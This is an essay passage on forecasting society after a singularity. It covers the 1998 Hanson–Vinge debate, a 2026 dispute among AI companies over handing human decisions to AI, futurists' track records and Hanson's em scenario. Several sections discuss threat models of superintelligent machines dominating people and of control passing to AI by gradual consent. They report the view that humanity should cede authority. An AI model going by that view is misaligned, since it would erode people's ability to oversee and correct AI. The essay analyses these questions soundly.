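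The evidence on how people cope with being outdone by machines is fairly reassuring, at least for the many who were never the best in their field. A club player in 1990 already knew that Kasparov would beat her every time, so she lost nothing when Deep Blue beat him. Those who suffered were at or near the top, and many of them adapted. Mathematics is less reassuring, because being surpassed there threatens careers and the training of students as well as pride, but even the medallists do not propose to stop doing mathematics. These few professions are full of people who love their work, and an accountant who never much liked accounting may have less reason to carry on, so we should not generalise from them.

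Many societies have also believed in minds far above their own. Greek cities consulted the god Apollo at Delphi before wars and new settlements. In 480 BC, with a Persian army approaching, the oracle told the Athenians to trust in a "wooden wall". Herodotus says they argued about what this meant until the politician Themistocles persuaded them that it meant ships. Although they believed that Apollo knew far more than they did, they still had to debate, vote and row the ships themselves.

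Belief in a wiser mind need not end self-government, since the Greeks consulted Apollo and still governed themselves. But Apollo gave short, ambiguous advice and did no administrative work. A machine that gave clear advice about every budget and court case, and could then carry it out, would leave much less for an assembly to argue about. Priests and politicians who could speak for Apollo acquired some of his authority. The owners of a superintelligent machine might gain authority in a similar way, with the added advantage that the machine would actually answer questions.

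### Feynman and the bacteria

In Hanson's 1998 discussion, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that machines might become far more intelligent than people without taking charge of them. He called an AI "dominant" if it seized control of every area in which people care about being dominant, and he thought this far from certain. Highly intelligent beings may have neither the wish nor the ability to run other people's lives, he argued, giving the example that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President.

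His second example was bacteria. Humans are much cleverer than bacteria, yet both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth, depending on what "dominant" means. They thrive together because they mostly need different things. Superintelligent machines might likewise prefer a niche that people hardly use. Parts of human life would then go on much as before, and people might even use the machines, as they use the fungus that produces penicillin.

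Vinge found much of this plausible. He agreed that nobody really dominates bacteria, and added that people might even mistake a superhuman mind for a force of nature. Machines might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. But he cautioned that second- and third-rate superhumans might get stuck in our part of the universe. The best machines could leave, and the ones that stayed could still be far too clever for us.

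The machines of 2026 use the same land and electricity as people, so people already have to compete for these resources, though so far they compete with the machines' owners rather than the machines themselves. In the *Newsweek* article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed the building of a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that such centres would raise the cost of electricity.

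The bacteria are a poor comparison for another reason. They flourish as a group while people kill them by the billion with soap, but individual bacteria don't have plans that this could frustrate, as people do. If humanity survived in that way, it might still be numerous, but it would have no standing.

Feynman never held political office, but he helped to build the atomic bomb. In 1986, as a member of the commission on the Challenger disaster, he dipped a piece of rubber seal in iced water on camera and changed the public understanding of why the space shuttle had exploded. Governments wanted what he knew, so he had influence without seeking power. Nielsen is right that intelligence need not bring a desire to dominate, but people may hand power to whoever gives the best advice, whatever the adviser wants.

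### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, AI companies began to quarrel publicly about this possibility. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, described a view that Mills said was common inside Anthropic. According to people familiar with the company's internal discussions, some employees agreed that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases it should.

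The argument starts with cars, since it seems reasonable for people to drive much less once statistics show that machines drive more safely. If machines also become better than people at preventing disasters and curing diseases, people will die if we refuse to let machines decide, so keeping control could itself be wrong. Mills cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that seem to support parts of this argument. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. But she also noted his view that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

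Amodei's rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. His reply, covered in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), put self-determination above efficiency and security. He said he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

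All these people had commercial interests. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its competitors stood to gain by making it look sinister. The reported views of unnamed employees are also weak evidence of what a company intends. But the dispute is good evidence that people who build these systems think power could pass to AI by consent. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus" of the industry. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), in The Harvard Crimson, reports a Harvard lecture in which he said that people share it because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who told her much the same and considered rule by a benevolent AI at least better than everyone dying.

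Ball urged his audience to reject the consensus, but *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay based on the lecture, describes a practical obstacle to doing so. Each new AI ability creates an emergency, such as a wave of software flaws to repair, and officials will probably write much of their AI policy during these emergencies. A government could then hand over a great deal without ever debating whether to do so.

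Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks makes sense for a single task, since the passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go, but it's harder to maintain as the tasks add up. Suppose a city lets machines assess benefit claims, then set bus routes, then draft the budget, and each does the job better than the officials did. No one has voted for rule by AI, but a councillor who wants to change something has to overrule a system whose reasoning she may not be able to follow. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears something like this more than killer robots. He imagines that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

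Some delegation is already hard to classify. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing code is a task, but some of that code helps to build the next model. Amodei says that people must supervise this process because AI could otherwise improve faster than they could control it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and a colleague published on 30 November, goes further and proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people.

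### When machine judgement is better and cheaper

A human checker becomes less useful as machines improve, and a simple calculation shows that her review can even start to add mistakes. Suppose that a machine gets a share e of its decisions wrong, that a human reviewer corrects a share d of those errors, and that she wrongly overturns a share f of the decisions that were right. Her review reduces the number of mistakes only if

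e·d > (1 − e)·f.

Suppose the reviewer catches half of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of its correct decisions. If the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, she corrects 50 of every 1,000 decisions and spoils 18, so her review is well worth having. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she corrects 5 and spoils about 20. The city would then make fewer mistakes without her, even if she worked for nothing. With these figures, she adds more errors than she removes when the machine's error rate is below about 4 per cent.

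Chess programs have improved so much since 2005 that a player who overrules one usually makes the position worse. That year, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Many people concluded that a human with a machine would always beat a machine alone.

Beyond that point, people need a reason other than accuracy to keep the final decision. A defendant may have a right to be judged by someone who could imagine being on trial, and voters may prefer to make their own decisions even when a machine would make better ones. Democracies already accept this kind of reasoning when they let voters, rather than experts, choose the government.

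There is also evidence that people keep making decisions themselves long after a more accurate method is available. In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared the judgement of doctors, psychologists and other experts with simple formulas. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. Similar results had been appearing since the 1950s, yet experts went on making most of these decisions. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that an algorithm could have cut the number of people whom New York judges jailed before trial by up to 42 per cent with no rise in crime, but judges still make these decisions.

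Unlike judges, American lenders had handed most routine credit-card applications to scoring formulas by the 1990s. The likely explanation is competition, the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which banks face and judges don't. If so, people will give up the final decision first where keeping it puts them at a disadvantage to rivals. War is the most worrying case. Mills reports Amodei's argument that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first.

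These examples don't settle what would happen with superintelligence, because the old formulas had only a small advantage and could not run a hospital or a court. A 10 per cent gain in accuracy is easy to give up. Keeping human doctors in charge would be harder if everyone knew that it caused thousands of deaths a year.

The best evidence would come from places where a machine's judgement is already clearly better and cheaper than that of the people available. Researchers could record who has the formal power to overrule the machine, how often they do, and what happens to them afterwards. They would learn even more from cases in which people took a decision back from a machine that was doing well, only because they wanted to make it themselves. They could then check whether people were still able to take the decision back after ten years, when the officials who knew how to do the job had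 retired.

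## Whether anyone can foresee a society after the singularity

Nobody has lived in a society where machines outdid people at everything, so any description of one is a forecast. Such forecasts would be worthless if Bostrom's third claim about the singularity, unpredictability, were true. Several commentators in Hanson's 1998 discussion rejected that claim, and Vinge partly conceded the point.

### A wall or a fog

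As a young writer in the 1960s, Vinge offered the editor John W. Campbell a story about the first human with superhuman intelligence. Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. In 1993 Vinge described "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which things were unknowable. People would understand superhuman minds as little as goldfish understand people.

Hanson thought it was wrong to compare humans to goldfish. Goldfish don't understand people because they can't handle abstract ideas at all, but humans have a general language, which lets them follow an explanation of almost anything if it is detailed enough. For example, physicists learned a great deal about quantum computers within a few years, before anyone had built one. Teams also understand and manage things that are too complicated for any one member. Hanson thought our view of the future "fades into a fog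 of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a wall.

In an email that July, Hanson had also argued that there is no date after which present knowledge becomes useless. He wrote that the best experts on banking already knew things relevant to banking after the singularity, and that in ten years people would know more about the year 2098 than they did then. One reply was that such knowledge is worthless if banking no longer exists by that time, and that an ecologist who studied food webs would be a better guide, though still a totally unreliable one. But anyone who prefers the ecologist is already forecasting that competition for resources will outlast banks.

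Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, argued from the theory of computation. With pencil, paper and enough patience, a person can carry out any calculation that a computer can. A superior mind might therefore differ from a human one in capacity rather than in kind, as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with four kilobytes. Sullivan proposed that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility", but added that he might never know if he was wrong.

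The weakness of this argument is the time a person would need. A large AI model performs roughly a trillion arithmetic operations to produce a single word. Someone doing one operation per second would take more than 30,000 years to work out that word, and would probably still not know why the model produced it. Sullivan partly allowed for this by accepting that beings who thought a thousand times faster might "swamp us all", but he doubted that people who were changing along with the technology would lose track of it.

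Predicting something often requires much less than understanding it. A chess player who faces a far stronger program can't predict its next move, or she could play as well as it does. But she can predict that it will win, because she knows its goal. The programmer Hal Finney made a similar point about insects. Butterflies treat humans as large animals to avoid, and lice treat them as food and shelter. Neither knows what humans think about, but their crude models of human behaviour work well enough to keep them alive.

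Bostrom also based predictions on goals. If people build a superintelligence without a serious mistake, it will have the values they gave it and will use its great power to push the world towards what those values favour. Someone who knew who would build it and what they wanted could therefore predict a good deal. Bostrom also expected superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected them to behave roughly as economists expect rational agents to. Nielsen added that physics would limit even the cleverest machine. In 1982, for example, physicists proved from facts known since the 1920s that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

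Some of these predictions are more useful than others for understanding how human life would change. The speed of light has no bearing on whether people will need doctors or parliaments. Bostrom's method would help much more, but it requires knowing whose values the machines will serve and assumes that they will actually serve them. He also conceded that people might know the dominant value but be unable to work out which world would best satisfy it, or what living there would feel like.

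In his replies, Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, a superhuman's mind might be mostly unconscious, as a human's is, and its conscious part could be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He was confident only of the milder claim that progress would be different in kind from past progress and less knowable.

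In an essay attached to an early copy of these replies, Vinge, too, described the post-human era at length after calling it "beyond human knowing". He took one model from bacteria, which pass genes to each other so that even the losers' solutions survive, and another from companies, which merge and split. Minds might likewise join to work on a hard problem and then separate into "smaller souls" for tasks that required moving around. When Vinge later reduced his position to two mild claims for the email list, Hanson complained that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

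A limited claim about unpredictability is easier to defend than the strong claim that people can know nothing about the world after the singularity. The strong claim would also undermine the belief that the singularity will transform human life, because people who could know nothing about the world after it could not know that it would be different. Anyone who says that everything will change must have a reason, for instance that machines will do research or that medicine will overcome ageing, and any such reason is knowledge about that later world. Total ignorance would not support the expectation that life will go on as usual either. Bostrom pointed out in 1998 that people who could not anticipate the effects of their actions would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well.

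A more modest and consistent position is that we can foresee a great change but not its details. Someone who sees a dam about to burst knows that the valley will look very different tomorrow, although she can't say where each house will end up. Bostrom later wrote that predictability is a matter of degree, and that ruling out even one scenario makes the future somewhat predictable. Predictability doesn't have to decline with time. An hour into a journey, a traveller could be almost anywhere, but after five hours she has probably arrived.

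### Forecasts made while industry was spreading

Industrialization offers a test of whether people can foresee a transformed society, because people wrote down what they expected while it was happening. Few people had tried before then. Bostrom cites the economist Robert Heilbroner, who argued that until about 1700 almost everyone expected material life to stay the same.

Some of the earliest forecasts were about leisure. In a letter of 1784, Benjamin Franklin passed on another writer's calculation that if every man and woman did four hours of useful work a day, they would produce all the necessities and comforts of life. The calculation was right about what people could produce, since workers in rich countries have long been able to earn the comforts of 1784 in much less than four hours a day. But they kept working longer because they wanted better houses, cars and hospitals. English workers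 had also lost many of their holidays during the first decades of industry.

In 1794, the Marquis de Condorcet finished a sketch of human progress in which he predicted the end of slavery, equal rights for women, independence for colonies, pensions for the old, much longer lives, and couples choosing to have fewer children. Most of this has happened, at least in law and in many countries. He was wrong to expect an end to war, and he said little about the factories and industrial cities where so many people would work and live. His record is evidence against the claim that nobody can foresee a change in values, though he largely assumed that other people would come to share his own.

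The American historian Henry Adams came closest to predicting a singularity, and Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count him as an overlooked forerunner of the idea. In 1904 Adams estimated that the useful power people got from coal had doubled every ten years since 1840, and he proposed a general "law of acceleration". Another century at that pace would have multiplied the power by 2^10, or about a thousand. But world energy use rose only about tenfold during the twentieth century, and better engines made up only a small part of the difference.

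In 1909 he extended the law to human thought. He divided history into phases and supposed that each phase lasted the square root of the number of years in the one before. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last √300 years, or about 17, and the next would last √17, or about 4. Thought would then reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two phases would last 20 years and about 4.5 years, and the limit would come in 2025.

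Adams deserves little credit for the second date, though it looks remarkably accurate because machines were solving famous problems in mathematics by 2026. His rule also gave 1921, and its results depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so someone who counted in months would give the electrical phase five years instead of 17.

Keynes made the most successful forecast and one of the most famous mistakes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Great Depression was starting, he predicted that the standard of living in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high a century later. By the mid-2020s, output per person was between four and five times its 1930 level in Britain and about six times in the United States. He was right even though he had wrongly assumed that there would be no major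 wars and no large increase in population.

Keynes also expected people to work about 15 hours a week, and Americans still work more than twice that. He thought people would reach a point where they had enough. He recognised the desire to be better off than one's neighbours might never be satisfied, but he gave it too little weight. Some of the leisure he predicted did arrive, but in a form he had not described: people now start work later in life and may live for twenty years after they retire.

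Keynes worried about how his grandchildren would manage without jobs, and he offered the wives of rich men as a warning of how hard people might find it to fill their time. He did not foresee how the family would change as many more wives took paid work. In the United States about one married woman in eight had paid work in 1930, and more than half do now.

### How futurists have scored

These examples could mislead, because people remember forecasts that were strikingly right or wrong. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), tried to avoid this by choosing three science fiction writers famous for their stories rather than their forecasts: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Researchers at the firm Arb collected 475 files of the writers' essays, books and interviews, about a third of their non-fiction. They pulled out every prediction they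 could find, and contractors judged each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

The table covers predictions for at least 30 years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. The last column is derived from Karnofsky's figures by subtraction.

| Writer | All predictions correct | Predictions of what technology could do | Predictions involving the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
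| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 171 of 389 (44%) | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

A score of 44 per cent means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and look at photographs on their phone screens. He also thought that vehicles would travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky judged Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein poor. Only one of Heinlein's 17 most difficult predictions was right. Karnofsky concluded that thoughtful people are mediocre but not hopeless at making casual guesses about the distant future.

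The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher the same year in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written, so one that came true several years late counted as false. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, Kurzweil 7 per cent and the business futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Many of the others had been too vague to grade. For comparison, Luu added a few people he remembered as good forecasters, including the software engineer Steve Yegge, who was right about half the time when predicting five to ten years ahead. Luu acknowledged that choosing people from memory could bias the comparison.

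Kurzweil's score depends heavily on how people mark his predictions. An admirer gave him 86 per cent, and Luu gave him 7 per cent for the same list. Karnofsky relied on volunteers who had marked 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and reported that false or weakly false verdicts outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. Luu objected that a "weakly true" prediction is false, and that adding up votes from people who had marked different questions was meaningless. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a response on a discussion forum, removed the volunteers who had skipped many questions and recounted. Kurzweil got 3 of the 105 right if a prediction counts as true only when its average verdict is very close to "true", and 14 if "true" need only be the most common verdict.

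Even in the most generous of these counts, 13 per cent of predictions were outright successes. Most of the remaining difference between Karnofsky and Luu comes from whom they studied. Professional futurists sell books by promising revolutions, whereas Clarke often predicted that progress would be unexciting. Forum commenters made another good point against Luu, who criticises futurists for being too certain but refuses to grade any prediction that says something "may" happen, which excludes their most cautious statements.

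A third assessment gave a result close to Karnofsky's. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. According to Open Philanthropy's review of their book, the researcher Richard Albright had eight experts rate the forecasts on a five-point scale, and they judged about 45 per cent accurate. Forecasts about computers and communications were far more accurate than the rest, probably because those technologies were already improving steadily.

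A success rate of around 45 per cent makes a forecast worth reading, but it is too low to support a long chain of reasoning. If a picture of the future depends on five independent guesses, each with a 44 per cent chance of being right, all five will be right only about once in 60 attempts.

### What forecasters saw and what they missed

The three novelists were better at predicting what machines would be able to do than what the consequences would be. This might be partly because the questions about machines were easier, since many of Clarke's predictions were about rocketry. But a 1967 film about family life in 1999, made by the electronics company Philco-Ford, has the same weakness. It correctly predicted that people would shop on screens at home, but it kept the household roles of the 1960s, with the wife choosing clothes on her screen and the husband paying for them on his.

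Bostrom argues that people can study whether a technology is possible before anyone builds it, because that depends on physics, but that its use is harder to predict because it depends on laws, fashions, rival inventions and accidents. Birth rates are also hard to predict, because they depend on millions of private decisions. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He underestimated how much food farmers would learn to grow, and he did not expect birth rates to fall as far as they have without coercion. Women then had about five children on average and now have fewer than two and a half.

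Luu found that futurists tended to see only the benefits of a technology or only the harm. Several predicted that computers would let factories receive parts exactly when they needed them, but none mentioned that such a system would be fragile, as manufacturers discovered when the pandemic interrupted their supplies in 2020. Others expected computers to give everyone a life of leisure. The designer Jacque Fresco claimed to predict the future from the values people would hold, but he assumed that they would share his own. Condorcet had done much the same and was mostly right, so the method can work, but nobody has found a way to tell in advance when it will.

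Forecasts of a change in basic human limits have usually been too early. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He said it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but Luu's figures put the rate at about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, and in his 2024 book he moved it to the early 2030s. Repeated delays are a good reason to distrust the next date from the same method, though they don't prove that the change will never happen.

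Sceptics who fit curves to the past have made similar mistakes. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that growth always levels off, in a curve shaped like an S, where Kurzweil sees endless acceleration. Fisher and Severini point out that in 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, while in the United States it has since passed 90. Early data can't tell the two views apart. An S-curve with ceiling L follows

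L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where r is the early growth rate and m is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling. While the quantity is below 1 per cent of L, the S-curve differs from a pure exponential by less than 1 per cent. People who measure it at that stage know how fast it is growing but learn almost nothing about where it will stop.

Forecasts of whether people will keep a say in how machines run the world may be the least reliable, because the outcome depends on politics, including elections, wars and court cases that nobody can foresee. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' political forecasts looking about five years ahead were little better than chance. A confident prediction either way therefore deserves less trust than a prediction that machines will be able to do people's work.

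### What the main comparisons predict

Because direct forecasts are weak, most writers rely on comparisons with past changes. Four comparisons are common, and each suits a different conclusion.

| Comparison | What it shares with the singularity | Where it breaks down | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rise of humans | A new kind of mind outdoes older ones at nearly everything that brings power | Other apes did not design humans or choose their aims | People lose their standing and survive if the machines allow it |
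| Farming | Numbers and output grow much faster than before | Farmers had the same kind of mind as foragers, and rulers needed their labour | Far more minds, steeper hierarchies and perhaps worse lives for most |
| Industry | Machines take over work, and change is visible within one lifetime | Inventors, owners and workers were all human | A hard transition, then great wealth, with people still in charge |
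| Contact between unequal societies | One side has much better tools and its own plans | Both sides had equally good brains and could learn from each other | Anything from ruin to rapid catching up |

All four comparisons suggest large changes in circumstances, and they differ mainly in what they imply about people's standing. Which fits best depends on whether the machines will have aims of their own. If they do, the rise of humans and contact between societies are closer. If the machines reliably do what their owners want, farming and industry are closer, because the question is then how some people will treat others. But in both of those cases the powerful needed workers, which may no longer be true.

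Contact between societies is the most useful comparison for the dispute over comprehension, because it shows that people can understand a stronger party and still be unable to resist it. The British explorer James Cook reached New Zealand in 1769. By the 1840s many Māori could read, and they owned muskets, mills and trading ships. They understood the British well enough to bargain with them, sell them flour and fight them. Yet by the end of the century they had lost most of their land, and their population had fallen from perhaps 100,000 to 42,000 in 1896, largely because of imported diseases.

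In Japan the outcome was very different. American warships forced their way into Edo Bay in 1853, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia with a modern navy. Japan had over 30 million people, an effective government, few foreign settlers and about 50 years to catch up. These advantages mattered at least as much as how well the Japanese understood the Americans. So even if Hanson is right that people would understand superintelligent machines, Vinge could still be right to worry about what the machines would do. People could also have much less than 50 years to adapt, and they could not catch up with machines just by going to school.

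### A detailed forecast: *The Age of Em*

In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson tried to predict what society would be like after the singularity. He assumes that people will be able to upload human minds before they can build other machines as capable. He calls an uploaded mind an "em", short for emulation, and works out the consequences mainly from standard economics.

In Hanson's scenario, ems are cheap to copy, so employers make more of them until wages fall to about the cost of running one. Employers copy the best workers, so most ems descend from fewer than a thousand people. Ems who work together need fast connections, so they gather in a few dense, hot cities full of computers. A typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so it experiences a year in less than nine hours. Busy ems make copies of themselves that work for a few hours and then end or retire.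 The economy doubles every month or so, in line with Hanson's idea of growth modes, and the era lasts a year or two before something else replaces it. Ordinary humans live far from the cities and can't compete for jobs, but those who own property become rich.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that humans would copy the most docile minds and keep the copies as slaves. The ems' world would then serve human owners and not develop its own way of life. The blogger Scott Alexander thought Hanson's future was too familiar. He argued that companies that could copy minds would soon want to edit them, and might remove everything that didn't help with the work, perhaps including consciousness. Hanson had assumed that ems would be hard to alter in more than minor ways, so in his book they still fall in love and gossip.

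Both objections concern values and choices, which forecasters generally predict worst. A simpler problem is that Hanson's starting assumption, that brain emulations would come first, is probably wrong. By 2026, machines that were not copies of any brain were doing advanced research, while brain emulation was far behind. The largest complete wiring diagram of an adult brain published by 2024 was that of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

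Yet part of Hanson's analysis still holds, because it depends only on the workers being software. Companies already start many copies of an AI model for one job and shut them down when it is done. Cheap copies of any machine that could do a person's work would also put pressure on wages. The parts that require human minds fail, such as those about the ems' friendships and childhood memories. Hanson showed that a forecast can be useful even if only some of it comes true, but readers in 2016 had no reliable way to tell which parts would prove right.

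### A dispute about history or about technology

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, doubt that technical knowledge could settle such questions. They divide participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to match people across many tasks and profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who don't. They think the two sides disagree mainly about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about the machines. They identify three underlying questions that they don't think science can settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stagnate.

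They also criticise the common reliance on surveys of experts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used such surveys to conclude that machines would probably match humans by the middle of the century. Only 31 per cent of the people approached had replied, and about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' organisers. People who consider the subject important are more likely to attend such conferences and to answer. The objection is sound, but if the experts of that period were wrong, they now seem more likely to have underestimated the pace of progress than to have overestimated it.

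Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, and AI progress since then has largely answered one half of their first question. They cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that a system that learns from human behaviour is unlikely to do better than humans. Machines have now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which is clear evidence against his argument, at least in mathematics. It is no clearer than before whether such machines understand or experience anything. The answer matters much more to people who hope to live on as software than to people whose jobs a machine can do.

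Predicting society after the singularity looks harder than it did. Luu had found that deep knowledge of a field was the best basis for a forecast, but people with that knowledge have recently had trouble predicting even a year ahead. In 2025, for instance, Narayanan thought self-improving machines were far off, but in 2026 he came to take them seriously. Technical experts may still be the best at predicting what machines will do next, but that does not enable them to predict family life in 2100.

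On the third question, Fisher and Severini describe a contest between innovations and bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold up progress elsewhere. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. To keep progress steady, the world would then have to increase its research effort by about 5.5 per cent a year. The number of human researchers can't grow that fast for long, but the number of machines easily might if the cost of running them kept falling several-fold a year. The bottlenecks would then be tasks that machines could not take over or speed up, such as long medical trials. Results in mathematics are little guide to these tasks, because a proof doesn't need a laboratory or patients.

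So technical evidence now matters more to the question of what machines can do, and Fisher and Severini's argument applies mainly to what will happen to people. Someone who thinks of the factory and someone who thinks of the gorilla can agree about every test result and still expect opposite futures. Evidence about who controls the machines might settle their disagreement.

Forecasting is also difficult because forecasts can influence what they predict. In the 1990s chip makers published a joint forecast of their industry's progress, and Luu recalls that companies then raced to beat it. Fisher and Severini see a similar effect in AI, where governments and companies that believe superior machines are inevitable hurry to build them first. Warnings can instead help prevent what they predict. If enough voters came to believe they were about to lose their say in how the world is run, they might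 elect a government that prevented it, and later critics would probably count the warning as a failed prediction.
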